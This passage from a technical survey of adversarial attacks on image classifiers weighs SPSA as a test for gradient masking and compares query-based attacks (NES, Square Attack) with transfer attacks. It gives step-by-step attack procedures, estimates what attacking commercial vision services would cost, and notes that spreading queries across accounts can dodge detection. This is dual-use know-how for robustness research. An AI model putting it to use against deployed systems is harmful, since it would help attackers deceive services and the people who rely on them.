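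SPSA needed so much computation against PixelDefend that Uesato and colleagues tested only 100 images, compared with 1,000 for the other defences. At 10% accuracy, the standard error is about 3 points, far too small to explain a 65-point drop. They also used a faster, gradient-based version of the cleaning step and acknowledge that exact figures may vary with the implementation. The result may also understate the attack's success, because a longer run, which would have needed even more computation, might have found more adversarial examples.

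Both results compare SPSA with a transfer attack, not with a gradient attack on the complete defence. They show that the original evaluations missed most of the adversarial examples. The conclusion that masked gradients were the obstacle comes from how the two defences work.

#### Broken by gradients

HGD, the denoiser that won the 2017 defence track, is an ordinary differentiable network, so an attacker can use its gradients. The original "white-box" test attacked the classifier without its denoiser. Uesato and colleagues ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier as a single network and reduced accuracy to zero.

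Random resizing and padding gives the attacker a slightly different model at every query. Uesato and colleagues drew a new size and position at each step and followed the gradient for that draw, which on average raises the expected loss. The original attack used 21 fixed patterns, and its images may have overfitted to those patterns.

They also tested a detector that uses PixelCNN to flag improbable images. With a threshold that flagged 1% of unaltered images, it caught 99.7% of adversarial images made with ordinary PGD. They then ran PGD on an objective that rewarded both misclassification and high probability. The new adversarial images were more probable than the originals, and the detector caught none of them.

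SPSA was needed for only two of the five defences. For the other three, a gradient attack was enough when aimed at the complete system or at the right objective. Athalye and colleagues, working at the same time, relied on repairing gradients and developed a separate technique for each of the three types of masking they identified.

### Adversarially trained models

Adversarial training was the one defence that Uesato and colleagues did not expect to be obscure. They used SPSA to look for a subtler form of masking, in which a jagged loss surface misleads PGD but SPSA's finite perturbations would smooth it out. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8, their network's accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA. SPSA alone fooled the network on only two of 1,000 images (0.2%), while PGD alone did so on about 4%.

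The two attacks also reached similar final losses on almost every image. SPSA's failure is some evidence because 8,192 directions give a fairly accurate gradient estimate at this image size, with a cosine similarity of about 0.85. Uesato and colleagues still describe the evidence as "far from conclusive".

#### A check that missed something

In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) repeated the check on a CIFAR-10 network they had trained partly on unlabelled images. They again used 8,192 directions, this time for 40 steps.

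| Attack | Accuracy at ε = 8 |
|---|---|
| SPSA | 64.9% |
| I-FGSM, 20 steps | 63.65% |
| PGD, 200 steps and 20 random starts | 61.1% |
| MultiTargeted | 56.3% |

SPSA beat PGD on few images, which Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues took as further evidence against masking. But accuracy fell by a further 4.8 points under MultiTargeted, a gradient attack that runs a separate targeted attack toward each wrong class and keeps the best result. PGD had therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 4.8% of images, and SPSA had given almost no indication of this.

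Extra computation does not explain MultiTargeted's gain, because PGD did slightly worse even with more steps in total (1,000 random starts of 100 steps each). The likelier cause is the objective, since PGD pushes toward whichever wrong class is currently closest and may stall there even when another class is within reach. SPSA used the same margin loss, so it could stall in the same way. Because SPSA replaces only the gradient, it cannot rule out a fault in the objective.

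On some images where only MultiTargeted succeeded, PGD reached different losses from different random starts, which Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues recognise as a sign of masking. They used the MultiTargeted result as their main measure of robustness, so SPSA, the weaker attack, did not inflate their claim.

#### A check with almost no power

Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models*, tested a network that examines an image in up to 16 successive glances. They compared it with a ResNet-152 and with DENOISE, a network that filters noise from its internal features. All three were adversarially trained on ImageNet. They ran the SPSA attack on 1,000 images, targeting a random wrong class, with ε = 16, 4,096 directions and 100 steps.

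SPSA produced the chosen class on only 1.9% to 2.2% of images, while PGD did so on at least 3.8% for every model in ten steps and at least 21.9% in 100. Zoran and colleagues conclude that masking does not explain the models' robustness, although they concede that the differences between models under SPSA are "not very informative".

The whole check is doubtful because SPSA missed most of the adversarial examples that PGD found, so it would probably also have missed any that PGD overlooked. The attack used up to 819,200 evaluations per image, but on 224-by-224-pixel images, a gradient estimate from 4,096 directions has a cosine similarity of only 0.16 with the true gradient. If all the gradient's components are equal in size, about 57% of the estimate's signs are correct.

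### What a failed attack can mean

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) gives a direct example of a misleading SPSA result. It compares several attacks, including AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, on ordinary and defended networks. The table gives accuracy at ε = 8.

| Network | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
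| ResNet-18 after 20 epochs of training | 3.0% | 0.0% | 12.0% | 0.0% |
| Failed training on FGSM examples | 73.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient clipping | 54.0% | 11.5% | 41.0% | 0.0% |

In the third row, SPSA reveals the masking that had made FGSM fail. In the last row, it does much worse than PGD. Anyone who took that gap as proof that the defence does not mask its gradients would credit it with 11.5% accuracy, although AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to zero.

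The first two rows also show what SPSA can do against networks with no defence. An evaluator can check whether SPSA's settings are strong enough by running it on an undefended network first. If that network's accuracy stays high, SPSA's failure against the defended model is little evidence that the defence works.

#### Randomness in the model

A model that draws fresh random numbers for each query adds noise to every score. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier has a margin of 5 on some image, and a perturbation with ε = 8 is just large enough to erase it, with every pixel value contributing equally. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, each component of the gradient is then about 0.052. With 8,192 directions and no randomness in the model, SPSA gets about 95% of the gradient signs right.

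Now let the model's randomness shift each margin measurement by a typical 0.5. With δ = 0.01, this adds an error to each component of

0.5 / (√2 × 0.01 × √8,192) ≈ 0.39

The error is more than seven times the signal, so SPSA gets only about 55% of the signs right. The adversarial example still exists, and an attacker who has the gradient could average it over random draws. A probe ten times as large would cut the error tenfold, as long as the loss stays roughly linear over that distance.

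#### A flat loss

Rounding can make the loss equal at all of SPSA's trial points. The usual loss is close to e⁻ᵐ when the true class leads by a margin of m logits. Single-precision arithmetic rounds 1 + e⁻ᵐ to 1 once m exceeds about 17, so the computed loss can be exactly zero at both points of a probe. The margin still changes, which is another reason to use it as the objective.

A badly chosen probe size can also make the attack fail, so an evaluator should repeat it with several values of δ.

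#### Defences aimed at the estimator

Some defences are designed to defeat score-based attacks. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes one that shapes the gradient information an attacker can recover from the scores. It is deterministic, does not lower accuracy on unaltered images, and adds about 15% to classification time. It reduced the success of four query attacks on two datasets. This may be worthwhile for a company that exposes only scores, but the defence is meant to make attacks like SPSA fail, so such a failure would not show that the model has no adversarial examples.

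More generally, Carlini and colleagues point out that researchers tuned existing attacks and their default settings on earlier defences, so a new defence may defeat them for incidental reasons. They say the evaluator has to ask why an attack might fail and adapt it accordingly. The description of SPSA in *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), the manual for a widely available attack library, lists the number of steps, the learning rate and the probe size as settings, but does not mention the number of directions, which largely determines how accurate the gradient estimate is.

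### The November 2026 study of kernel machines

A kernel machine classifies an input by comparing it with the training examples. Its scores are weighted sums of similarities:

f(x) = Σ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

The kernel K measures how similar x is to training example xᵢ. A Laplacian kernel falls off exponentially with distance, and a Gaussian kernel with squared distance. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, report that models using these kernels resist attack better than normally trained neural networks, and sometimes better than adversarially trained ones.

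On KMNIST, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters, a Gaussian kernel machine trained by logistic regression kept 73.4% accuracy at ε = 40, compared with 28.0% for an adversarially trained convolutional network. The kernel machine had no adversarial training, so masked gradients were an obvious alternative explanation for its higher accuracy, and Yadav and colleagues used SPSA to test for them.

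They averaged over 16 random directions per step, or 32 for logistic regression. They set the probe size to half of ε, capped at 0.001 on a 0 to 1 scale. Every budget in the table below reaches the cap, so the probe is always about a quarter of one pixel level, a tenth of the size Uesato and colleagues probably used.

| Model | PGD, ε = 8 | SPSA, ε = 8 | PGD, ε = 32 | SPSA, ε = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
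| Laplacian ridge regression | 86.7% | 89.7% | 35.5% | 72.8% |
| Laplacian logistic regression | 85.1% | 88.0% | 29.3% | 58.3% |
| Laplacian support vector machine | 82.9% | 88.3% | 26.9% | 76.3% |
| Gaussian support vector machine | 83.0% | 90.1% | 13.7% | 71.1% |
| Laplacian random features | 84.6% | 30.1% | 75.8% | 8.1% |

All five rows give accuracy on KMNIST. The first four models differ mainly in their kernel and training loss. The last model uses a large set of random features to approximate the kernel with less computation, instead of comparing inputs with training examples.

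#### Where SPSA found masking

At ε = 8, PGD results do not distinguish the random-feature model from the others. SPSA cuts its accuracy to 30.1% at the same ε, and at ε = 32 to below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. This result holds even if 16 directions are too few for a thorough search, because the attack still found images that the model misclassifies.

Yadav and colleagues attribute the masking to the distribution of the random features. Each feature is a wave such as cos(w·x), and for the Laplacian kernel the frequencies w come from a heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, so a few are enormous. The slope of one wave along a direction v, first exactly and then as SPSA measures it, is

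exact slope: −sin(w·x) · (w·v)

SPSA: −sin(w·x) · sin(δ w·v) / δ

The exact slope of a wave grows without limit as its frequency rises, so a few very fast waves can dominate the gradient even though they don't indicate how the loss changes over a short distance. The measured slope never exceeds 1/δ, which is 1,000 in the study's settings. This cap supports Yadav and colleagues' explanation and shows why even a small probe could help.

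#### Where SPSA found nothing

For the other models, Yadav and colleagues conclude that SPSA's weakness relative to PGD confirms the absence of masking, but SPSA was too weak to support that conclusion. At ε = 32, it left the Gaussian support vector machine with 71.1% accuracy, although PGD had shown that at most 13.7% of the images were safe. Since SPSA missed more than half of the adversarial examples known from PGD, it could easily have missed others that PGD did not find.

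The number of directions helps explain the gap. The images have 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 values. The table compares the accuracy of the four studies' gradient estimates, assuming a linear loss.

| Study | Pixel values | Directions per step | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8,192 | 0.85 |
| Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues | 3,072 | 8,192 | 0.85 |
| Zoran and colleagues | 150,528 | 4,096 | 0.16 |
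| Yadav and colleagues | 784 | 16 | 0.14 |
| Yadav and colleagues, logistic regression | 784 | 32 | 0.20 |

Using 16 directions per step would take 3,200 evaluations per image over 100 steps, the number of steps Yadav and colleagues used for PGD. The 2018 attacks could use up to 1.6 million. Matching those attacks' cosine similarity on these small images would take about 2,100 directions per step. Changing one pixel value at a time would give an almost exact gradient of a smooth loss in 1,568 evaluations.

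The check is still useful because it exposed the random-feature model with the same small budget, so masking of that kind and severity would probably have shown up in the other models too. Yadav and colleagues also expect kernel machines to have smooth losses, which would suit gradient attacks. But the SPSA results cannot show that PGD's accuracy figures are accurate, or rule out masking on a smaller share of images. Both attacks also used cross-entropy, the usual training loss, so a flaw in that objective could affect both.

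### The same inference in other papers

Many papers treat a defence as having passed a test if a gradient-free attack has little effect on it. *REGroup* (2020) calls the SPSA check standard practice and reports accuracy under attack of 71% with a ResNet-50 and 58% with a VGG-19, compared with 0% for the same networks without the defence. The 0% is a useful control if the attack queried the defended model itself, but if it only reused images that had fooled the undefended network, it was a transfer attack, which tests whether those images also fool the defended model.

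*MPD-SGR* (2025) applies a checklist for gradient masking to spiking neural networks, which pass discrete pulses between units and therefore need an approximate gradient. It reports that black-box attacks are weaker than white-box ones, as the checklist requires, and concludes from this and several other checks that there is no gradient masking. The other checks support this conclusion, particularly the finding that accuracy falls to chance as the perturbation budget grows. The black-box result adds little support unless the black-box attack was strong enough to compete with the white-box one.

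The check has also spread beyond images. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports success rates of 24.3% for Square, a score-based random search that averaged 2,847 queries, and 18.7% for HopSkipJump, which needs only labels and averaged 1,923. The paper infers genuine robustness from the similar results of its gradient-based and gradient-free attacks. Using different kinds of attack is sensible, but tests averaging a few thousand queries may measure the effort an attack takes more than the number of adversarial examples that exist.

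#### Checks that do not depend on SPSA

An evaluator can also remove the limit on perturbation size. With ε = 255, the attacker may replace the image entirely, so accuracy should fall to zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) applies this test to networks that read marks on voting ballots. A momentum attack left one ResNet-20 with 16% accuracy, which revealed gradient masking without any gradient-free queries. The cross-entropy loss was part of the problem, and the researchers then refined a different gradient attack.

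This test is one-sided as well. The gradient-clipping network in *Measuring the False Sense of Security* would have passed because unbounded PGD reduced its accuracy to 0%, yet PGD overstated its accuracy at ε = 8.

Running several attacks and counting an image as safe only if all of them fail removes the need to judge which attack is weaker. Evaluators already do this for attacks that may change a few pixels to any value. The standard ensemble combines a gradient attack, whose linear approximation becomes inaccurate over such large changes, with a random search that doesn't use gradients even where they would help. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (November 2026) merges the two into one search, which uses the gradient to propose which pixels to change and how, and the measured loss to decide whether to keep each change. A misleading gradient can still waste proposals, but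 it cannot by itself make the attack accept a bad one. On CIFAR-10, the merged attack ran 3.7 to 5 times as fast as the ensemble's members.

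## Measurements of query cost and attack strength

An SPSA attack that fails might have succeeded with more queries, so a measurement of its strength means little without the number of queries it used. Uesato and colleagues measured both for SPSA, NES and ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation), an attack that estimates the gradient one pixel value at a time. They ran each attack for up to 300 steps with ε = 2 on 100 ImageNet images, against a ResNet-50 with 75% accuracy on unaltered images.

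| Batch size | Most evaluations per image | Accuracy under SPSA | Accuracy under NES | Accuracy under ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76,800 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 512 | 153,600 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 614,400 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 2,457,600 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

The paper's caption calls these percentages success rates, but they are accuracy under attack. SPSA and NES never differ by more than one image.

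At the smallest batch size, ZOO hardly lowered accuracy. It needs two evaluations for each pixel value, so 76,800 evaluations cover at most 38,400 values, about a quarter of those in a 224-by-224 colour image. Uesato and colleagues also left out the methods for choosing promising pixels and reducing the number of dimensions that ZOO's inventors used on ImageNet. Their comparison therefore covers only the two ways of estimating a gradient and understates what the full ZOO attack can do.

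### What a batch counts

The evaluation figures depend on what "batch size" means. The paper's pseudocode draws n directions per step and evaluates the model twice for each, so every figure in that column would double if the batch size were n. The released code suggests that the lower count is right. CleverHans, the attack library that contains it, defines the true batch size as "the number of evaluated inputs for each update", which already includes both evaluations for each direction.

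On that reading, the batch of 8,192 in the main experiments contains 4,096 directions, and 100 steps take at most 819,200 evaluations instead of 1.6 million. The estimated cosine similarity with the true gradient on CIFAR-10 falls from 0.85 to 0.76, so the SPSA check on adversarially trained models is somewhat weaker than the pseudocode suggests.

The code also contained an error, described in the CleverHans bug report *TensorFlow Implementation of SPSA seems to calculate gradient incorrectly*. The code multiplied the gradient by δ, which made it 100 times too small at the default setting. This did little harm with Adam, whose steps depend little on the gradient's overall size, but reusing the estimate with plain gradient steps would have made the attack much weaker.

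### Small batches and large ones

The largest batch in the table used 32 times as many evaluations as the smallest, which alone could explain its success. Uesato and colleagues therefore compared batch sizes with equal numbers of evaluations, giving the smaller batches more steps. Attacks with small batches found their first adversarial examples sooner, but those with large batches eventually succeeded more reliably.

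The smaller batch leads early because the attacker can change the image after 256 evaluations instead of 8,192. If an image lies close to the boundary between two classes, a few inaccurate steps may be enough to push it across.

A simplified calculation shows why small batches can then get stuck. The image is 224 by 224, the loss is linear with gradient components of equal size, and each sign step is one fifth of ε. With 128 directions per step, the attacker gets about 51.2% of the signs right, so each pixel value drifts in the correct direction even though nearly half its steps go back. Once a pixel value reaches the ε limit in the correct direction, clipping cancels further steps that way but not the steps back. In the long run, the average pixel value settles only about 9% of the way from its original value to that limit.

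With 4,096 directions, the attacker gets 56.6% of the signs right, and the average settles at about 46%. On a linear loss, the attack achieves these same percentages of the largest possible change in the loss. The small batch needs few queries to succeed on an image that requires 5% of that change, but only the large batch succeeds on an image that requires 30%, no matter how many steps the small batch takes.

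Smaller steps would raise the limit for the small batch, but the attack would need more steps. Adam also averages over several steps, so the contrast is probably weaker in the real attack. Uesato and colleagues suggest smaller batches for attackers who need to save queries.

### Smaller images

On CIFAR-10, SPSA reduced a network's accuracy from 94.5% to under 5% with 2,048 evaluations. Estimating one full gradient by changing one input value at a time would have taken three times as many. All the attacks, including ZOO, reduced accuracy to 0% with fewer than 32,768 evaluations.

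A 224-by-224 image has 49 times as many pixel values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the same number of directions gives a much better gradient estimate on CIFAR-10. The larger perturbation budget may also have helped the attack on CIFAR-10, since the main experiments used ε = 8 there and ε = 2 on ImageNet.

Small images also reduce the advantage of changing every pixel value at once, as SPSA does. Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2018) tried SPSA in *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* but got the best results from their own gradient estimates, which in their basic form need queries in proportion to the number of pixel values. With these estimates, they reached nearly 100% success on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 784 pixel values per image.

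Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, shrank ImageNet pictures and found that query attacks and transfer attacks both succeeded less often on the smaller images. With fewer pixel values, the gradient takes fewer queries to estimate, but an L-infinity budget also allows fewer small changes that can add up. Image size alone therefore can't explain the low query counts on CIFAR-10.

### One evaluation per direction

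An attacker can nearly halve the number of queries per estimate by evaluating the unaltered image once and then only one side of each direction. *A note on hyperparameters in black-box adversarial examples* (2018) reports that this one-sided SPSA needed 10,244 queries on average, about a quarter fewer than the best two-sided attack. The random distribution used for the directions made little difference.

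The saving depended on the probe size δ. One-sided SPSA succeeded almost every time with δ = 0.0001 but less than one time in ten with δ = 0.01. Two-sided attacks always succeeded and were not sensitive to δ. This fits the Taylor expansion, where the second-derivative error cancels only if the attacker measures both sides.

The smaller probe may not work on a real service. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a δ of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of the smallest step in an 8-bit image, so saving the image in an ordinary file would round the probe away and every query would return the same scores.

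### NES with less and less information

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) measured how many more queries an attack needs when the target model returns less information. They attacked an Inception v3 with ε = 12.75 and gave each image a random target class. They used 1,000 images, or 100 when the attacker saw only labels.

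| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top class and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top class only | 90% | 2.7 million |

When the model returns all class probabilities, the attacker estimates the gradient of the target class's probability by NES and takes PGD steps. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries per step, so the median attack took 231 steps. If those queries form 25 pairs, the estimate for a linear function has a cosine similarity of about 0.01 with the true gradient. The attack could still succeed because it took many steps and had a query limit more than six times that of the ResNet-50 tests above.

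#### Only the top class and its score

When the model returns only its top class, the attacker cannot see the target class's probability on the original picture. Ilyas and colleagues therefore start from a picture of the target class, such as a dog, and work toward the original:

1. Pull the current image closer to the original, as far as possible while the target class stays in the model's output.
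2. Use NES to raise the target class's probability again.
3. Repeat until the image is within ε of the original.

This took about four times as many queries as the attack with all the probabilities.

#### Only the label

Ilyas and colleagues made a substitute score by adding slight random noise to the image 50 times and averaging how highly the target class ranked. An image far inside the target class's region keeps that label under noise more often than one near the edge. The attacker can then estimate the gradient of this score and proceed as before.

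Each value of the substitute score takes 50 queries instead of one. This accounts for nearly all of the further increase of about 54-fold in the number of queries.

#### Google Cloud Vision

Ilyas and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that labels images. The service returned a varying number of labels per image, with confidence scores that did not seem to be probabilities, and Google had not published the full set of labels. They started from a photograph of a dog and produced a picture that looks like a group of skiers but that the service labelled "dog" with a score of 91%.

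The perturbation budget was ε = 25.5, twice that of the main experiments, and the paper gives neither a success rate nor a query count for the service. The picture shows that a targeted query attack on a commercial system was possible in 2018, but it is little evidence of how often such attacks would work or how many queries they would need.

### Random search

An attacker with access to scores does not have to estimate a gradient. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, propose changes at random and keep the ones that help:

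1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, move every colour channel up or down by ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position and set each colour channel inside it to either ε above or ε below the original.
3. Evaluate the model once. Keep the change if it lowers the margin loss M, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat with gradually smaller squares until the model misclassifies the image or the queries run out.

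With a limit of 10,000 queries, the squares in a 224-by-224 image shrink from 50 pixels wide to 3. The large early squares make big changes and the smaller later ones refine the result, much like decreasing step sizes in a gradient-based attack.

#### Why it can need fewer queries

Every query in this random search tests an image that could be the final one. SPSA uses its queries only to choose a direction, and with a batch of 256 it has not taken its first step by the time the random search has tried 256 changes. The random search also keeps almost every pixel value as far from the original as the budget allows, as the most damaging perturbation would if the loss were linear.

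The attack uses squares because a filter in the first layer of a convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels. A compact block of changes can cover all the pixels under a filter at one position, while scattered changes cover only some of the pixels at many positions. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that, for a given number of changed pixels, a square or the shape nearest to one contains the largest number of complete filter positions.

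"Square Attack" tested each part of its design on a ResNet-50 with ε = 12.75. Changing scattered pixels with independent signs took 401 queries on average. Grouping the changes into squares lowered the average to 153, and giving each colour channel in a square a single sign lowered it to 73. Starting this last version from random noise instead of stripes raised the average to 91. The scattered version still needed fewer queries than Bandits, an attack that estimates gradients, so the search rule probably helps too, not only the shape of the changes.

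The table gives the average number of queries, with the failure rate in brackets. All attacks were untargeted and limited to 10,000 queries.

| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 957 (3.4%) | 727 (1.4%) | 394 (2.0%) |
| SignHunter | 471 (1.0%) | 129 (0.1%) | 95 (0.3%) |
| Square Attack | 197 (0.3%) | 73 (0.0%) | 31 (0.0%) |

SignHunter estimates only the signs of the gradient. The Square Attack needed a median of one query on VGG-16, so its initial stripes alone fooled the network on at least half the images.

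#### Averages over successful attacks

These averages leave out failed attacks, so a weak attack can appear to need few queries. Under an L2 budget on Inception v3, the Square Attack averaged 1,100 queries and another attack, SimBA, averaged 651. But SimBA failed on 35.5% of the images and the Square Attack on only 7.1%, so the Square Attack's average included many harder images. On the images where every attack in the comparison succeeded, the Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA 647.

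#### Strength with many queries

Random search can also match attacks that use the target's gradient. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, the Square Attack left 88.25% accuracy, compared with 88.13% for the best white-box attack known at the time. The Square Attack used up to 50 runs of 20,000 queries per image, for a maximum of one million.

The difference was much larger where the gradients were misleading. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked MNIST networks trained against L-infinity attacks, using an L2 budget of 2.5 with pixel values from 0 to 1. PGD with 100 random starts left 36.0% accuracy and Bandits left 32.4%, but the Square Attack left only 2.4%. Estimating a gradient from queries therefore does not always overcome gradient masking, and a defence that withstands SPSA may still fail against a search that uses no gradient at all.

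### How the attacks rank

Zheng, Yan and colleagues compared 29 query attacks published up to 2023. For untargeted attacks on ImageNet, they used ε = 7.65 and a limit of 10,000 queries. MCG was the best score-based attack, closely followed by PRGF. Both use a surrogate to guide their queries. Among attacks without a surrogate, the Square Attack was the best random search and SignHunter was the best gradient estimator.

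They did not test SPSA. At ε = 32, NES succeeded on only 79% of the images, while every other score-based attack succeeded on all of them. SPSA would probably have done about as badly, since its results on the ResNet-50 closely matched those of NES.

The query limit explains at least part of the low rank of SPSA and NES. In the tests by Ilyas and colleagues, the median targeted NES attack needed more than 10,000 queries, although making a model predict a chosen class is harder than making it predict any wrong class. Uesato and colleagues ran SPSA and NES for hundreds of thousands of evaluations, and both kept improving. Their low rank matters to an attacker who pays for each query, but much less to a researcher testing a defence on their own machine.

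Using a surrogate did not help at every perturbation budget. At ε = 1, the Square Attack, which uses no surrogate, tied with MCG for the highest success rate, 31% of images.

The ranking of attacks held up when Zheng, Yan and colleagues repeated the tests on five random sets of 1,000 images. But most attacks needed more queries per unit of success against a vision transformer and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, than against ResNet-50 and VGG-19. The Square Attack's average of 73 queries on ResNet-50 may therefore underestimate how many it needs against newer models.

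### Comparing transfer attacks with query attacks

MI-FGSM with one surrogate computes about ten gradients on the attacker's own machine and makes no queries to the target. Zheng, Yan and colleagues found that it transfers less well when run for more than ten steps of the same size, but 50 smaller steps could match or exceed the ten-step result.

The best-known results for the two kinds of attack differ in almost every setting:

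| | MI-FGSM | SPSA | NES | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong class | Any wrong class | Chosen class | Any wrong class |
| Target | Inception v4 | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 |
| ε | 16 | 2 | 12.75 | 12.75 |
| Surrogate gradients | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Target queries | 0 | Up to 2,457,600 | 11,550 (median) | 73 (average) |
| Result | 48.8% success | 0% accuracy | 99.2% success | 100.0% success |

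The difference in perturbation budget matters most. MI-FGSM could change each pixel value by eight times as much as SPSA could, which allows eight times the change in a linear loss. Dong and colleagues found that transfer success rose roughly in line with ε. If it is proportional to ε, a success rate of 48.8% at ε = 16 would shrink to about 6% at ε = 2. This is only a rough guess, but it shows how misleading it would be to compare 48.8% with SPSA's 0% accuracy without stating the budgets.

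The percentages also have different baselines. Dong and colleagues used only images that the models classified correctly. Uesato and colleagues picked 100 images at random, and the ResNet-50 probably misclassified about 25 of them before any attack. If so, SPSA at the smallest batch size, which reduced the network's accuracy to 29%, fooled it on about 61% of the images it had classified correctly.

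Ilyas and colleagues contrast their success rate of over 99% with the 18% that other researchers achieved with a targeted transfer attack on Clarifai's commercial image service. But Ilyas and colleagues attacked a network they ran themselves.

#### Studies with the same budget

Zheng, Yan and colleagues used ε = 7.65 for both untargeted query attacks and untargeted transfer attacks, but their summary reports the two on different targets. The query attacks target ResNet-50, while the transfer attacks use it as the surrogate and have their success rates averaged over 17 models. The fuller results allow a closer comparison because they include both kinds of attack on VGG-19, Inception v3 and the same vision transformer, although the two sets of images still differ.

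Uesato and colleagues compared SPSA with transfer attacks against JPEG compression and PixelDefend, using the same budget and target for both attacks. SPSA did better against both defences, even though the surrogate matched the target more closely than most attackers could manage. However, the transfer attacks did not use momentum, and the defences were designed to disrupt transferred perturbations, so the tests do not show how SPSA would compare with MI-FGSM on an undefended network.

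#### A rough break-even point

A useful comparison would find how many queries a query attack needs to overtake MI-FGSM on the same target. Results for Inception v3 give a rough idea. At ε = 16, MI-FGSM fooled it 36.3% of the time using a ResNet-50 surrogate in tests by Tao, Dai and colleagues, and 69.8% of the time using the best single surrogate in tests by Dong and colleagues. At the smaller perturbation budget of ε = 12.75, the Square Attack fooled it on about half the images after 24 queries and on 99.7% within the limit of 10,000 queries.

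These studies may have used different copies of Inception v3 and different images, so the break-even point is uncertain. But if the target returns scores, a single-surrogate transfer attack seems to save only tens of queries over the best random search, and far more over SPSA or NES. The saving seems larger still if the target returns only labels or accepts no test queries.

With more queries, SPSA reduced an undefended network's accuracy to 0%. But a transfer attacker gains little from more steps if the surrogate differs too much from the target, and can't tell in advance which images will fool the target.

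### Limits, prices and detection

The number of queries matters because queries can cost money. In 2018, one of Clarifai's services charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500, according to Ilyas and colleagues. At that price, the Square Attack's 73 queries would be free, the median NES attack would cost about $22, the full 2.46 million SPSA evaluations about $5,900, and the median label-only attack about $6,500.

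At these query counts, an attacker limited to one query per second would need just over a minute for the Square Attack, about three hours for the median NES attack, and 28 days for the longest SPSA attack.

A provider could also look for long runs of nearly identical images from one customer. SPSA is easy to spot this way because the trial images in each step differ from the current image by only δ per pixel value. Random search produces similar runs, though usually shorter ones. An attacker could spread the queries over several accounts, which adds to the cost. A transfer attack avoids this detection because the provider sees only the finished image.

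Other defences change the model's outputs instead of counting queries. Zheng, Yan and colleagues tested one that adds random noise to every input. They found that it mainly made attacks take more queries, while most still reached nearly the same success rate. Adversarial training lowered the success rate but left the number of queries about the same. AAA, which adjusts the scores to send the attacker in the wrong direction, sharply reduced the success of score-based attacks. It does not remove the adversarial examples, so it gives no protection against an image built on a surrogate.

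## Experiments that combine momentum, surrogates and gradient estimates

An attacker who can query the target may also have a surrogate, and can add momentum to an estimated gradient as easily as to an exact one. But momentum helps for a different reason in a query attack, where the attacker has only noisy estimates of the target's gradient and momentum averages out the noise. MI-FGSM has no sampling noise to remove, because it computes the surrogate's gradient exactly. Momentum seems to help there by keeping the image from fitting one surrogate too closely.

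### Momentum as noise reduction

The usual form of momentum here is an exponential average of the estimates ĝ:

mₜ = β · mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) · ĝₜ

An estimate from k steps ago has weight (1 − β)βᵏ. If the estimates have independent errors with variance σ², the variance of the average is σ² times the sum of the squared weights:

σ² · (1 − β)² · (1 + β² + β⁴ + …) = σ² · (1 − β)/(1 + β)

At β = 0.9, the variance of the averaged gradient estimate is σ²/19, as if the attacker had sent 19 batches of queries at every step instead of one. For a CIFAR-10 image and 128 directions per step, the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient would rise from 0.20 to 0.67.

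The gain from momentum depends on how the attacker uses the averaged gradient estimates. With plain steps on a linear loss and no perturbation budget, each estimate eventually moves the image by the same total amount with or without momentum. Sign steps benefit because averaging before taking the sign gets more signs right. For a 224-by-224 image and 128 directions, the share of correct signs would rise from 51.2% to about 55%, and each step would raise a linear loss 4.4 times as much on average.

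Momentum makes the gradient estimate lag behind the current gradient. At β = 0.9, the estimates being averaged have a mean age of nine steps. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) found a cosine similarity of about 0.9 between the gradients at successive steps of NES attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images. If the similarity kept falling by that factor with each further step, β = 0.9 would be equivalent to averaging only about five batches instead of 19, and no other value of β would do better.

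Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Adaptive Zeroth-Order Optimization at Ease*, proved an error bound that contains the same factor, (1 − β)/(1 + β), plus a term for lag. That term grows with the square of the step size and as β approaches 1. On a quadratic function of 10,000 variables, the average matched the true gradient better than single estimates did. Raising β improved the match until very high values made it slightly worse.

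### Adaptive momentum without gradients

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *ZO-AdaMM*, combined gradient estimates with a variant of Adam. Each step averages one-sided estimates over ten random directions and then applies

mₜ = β₁ · mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) · ĝₜ

vₜ = β₂ · vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) · ĝₜ²

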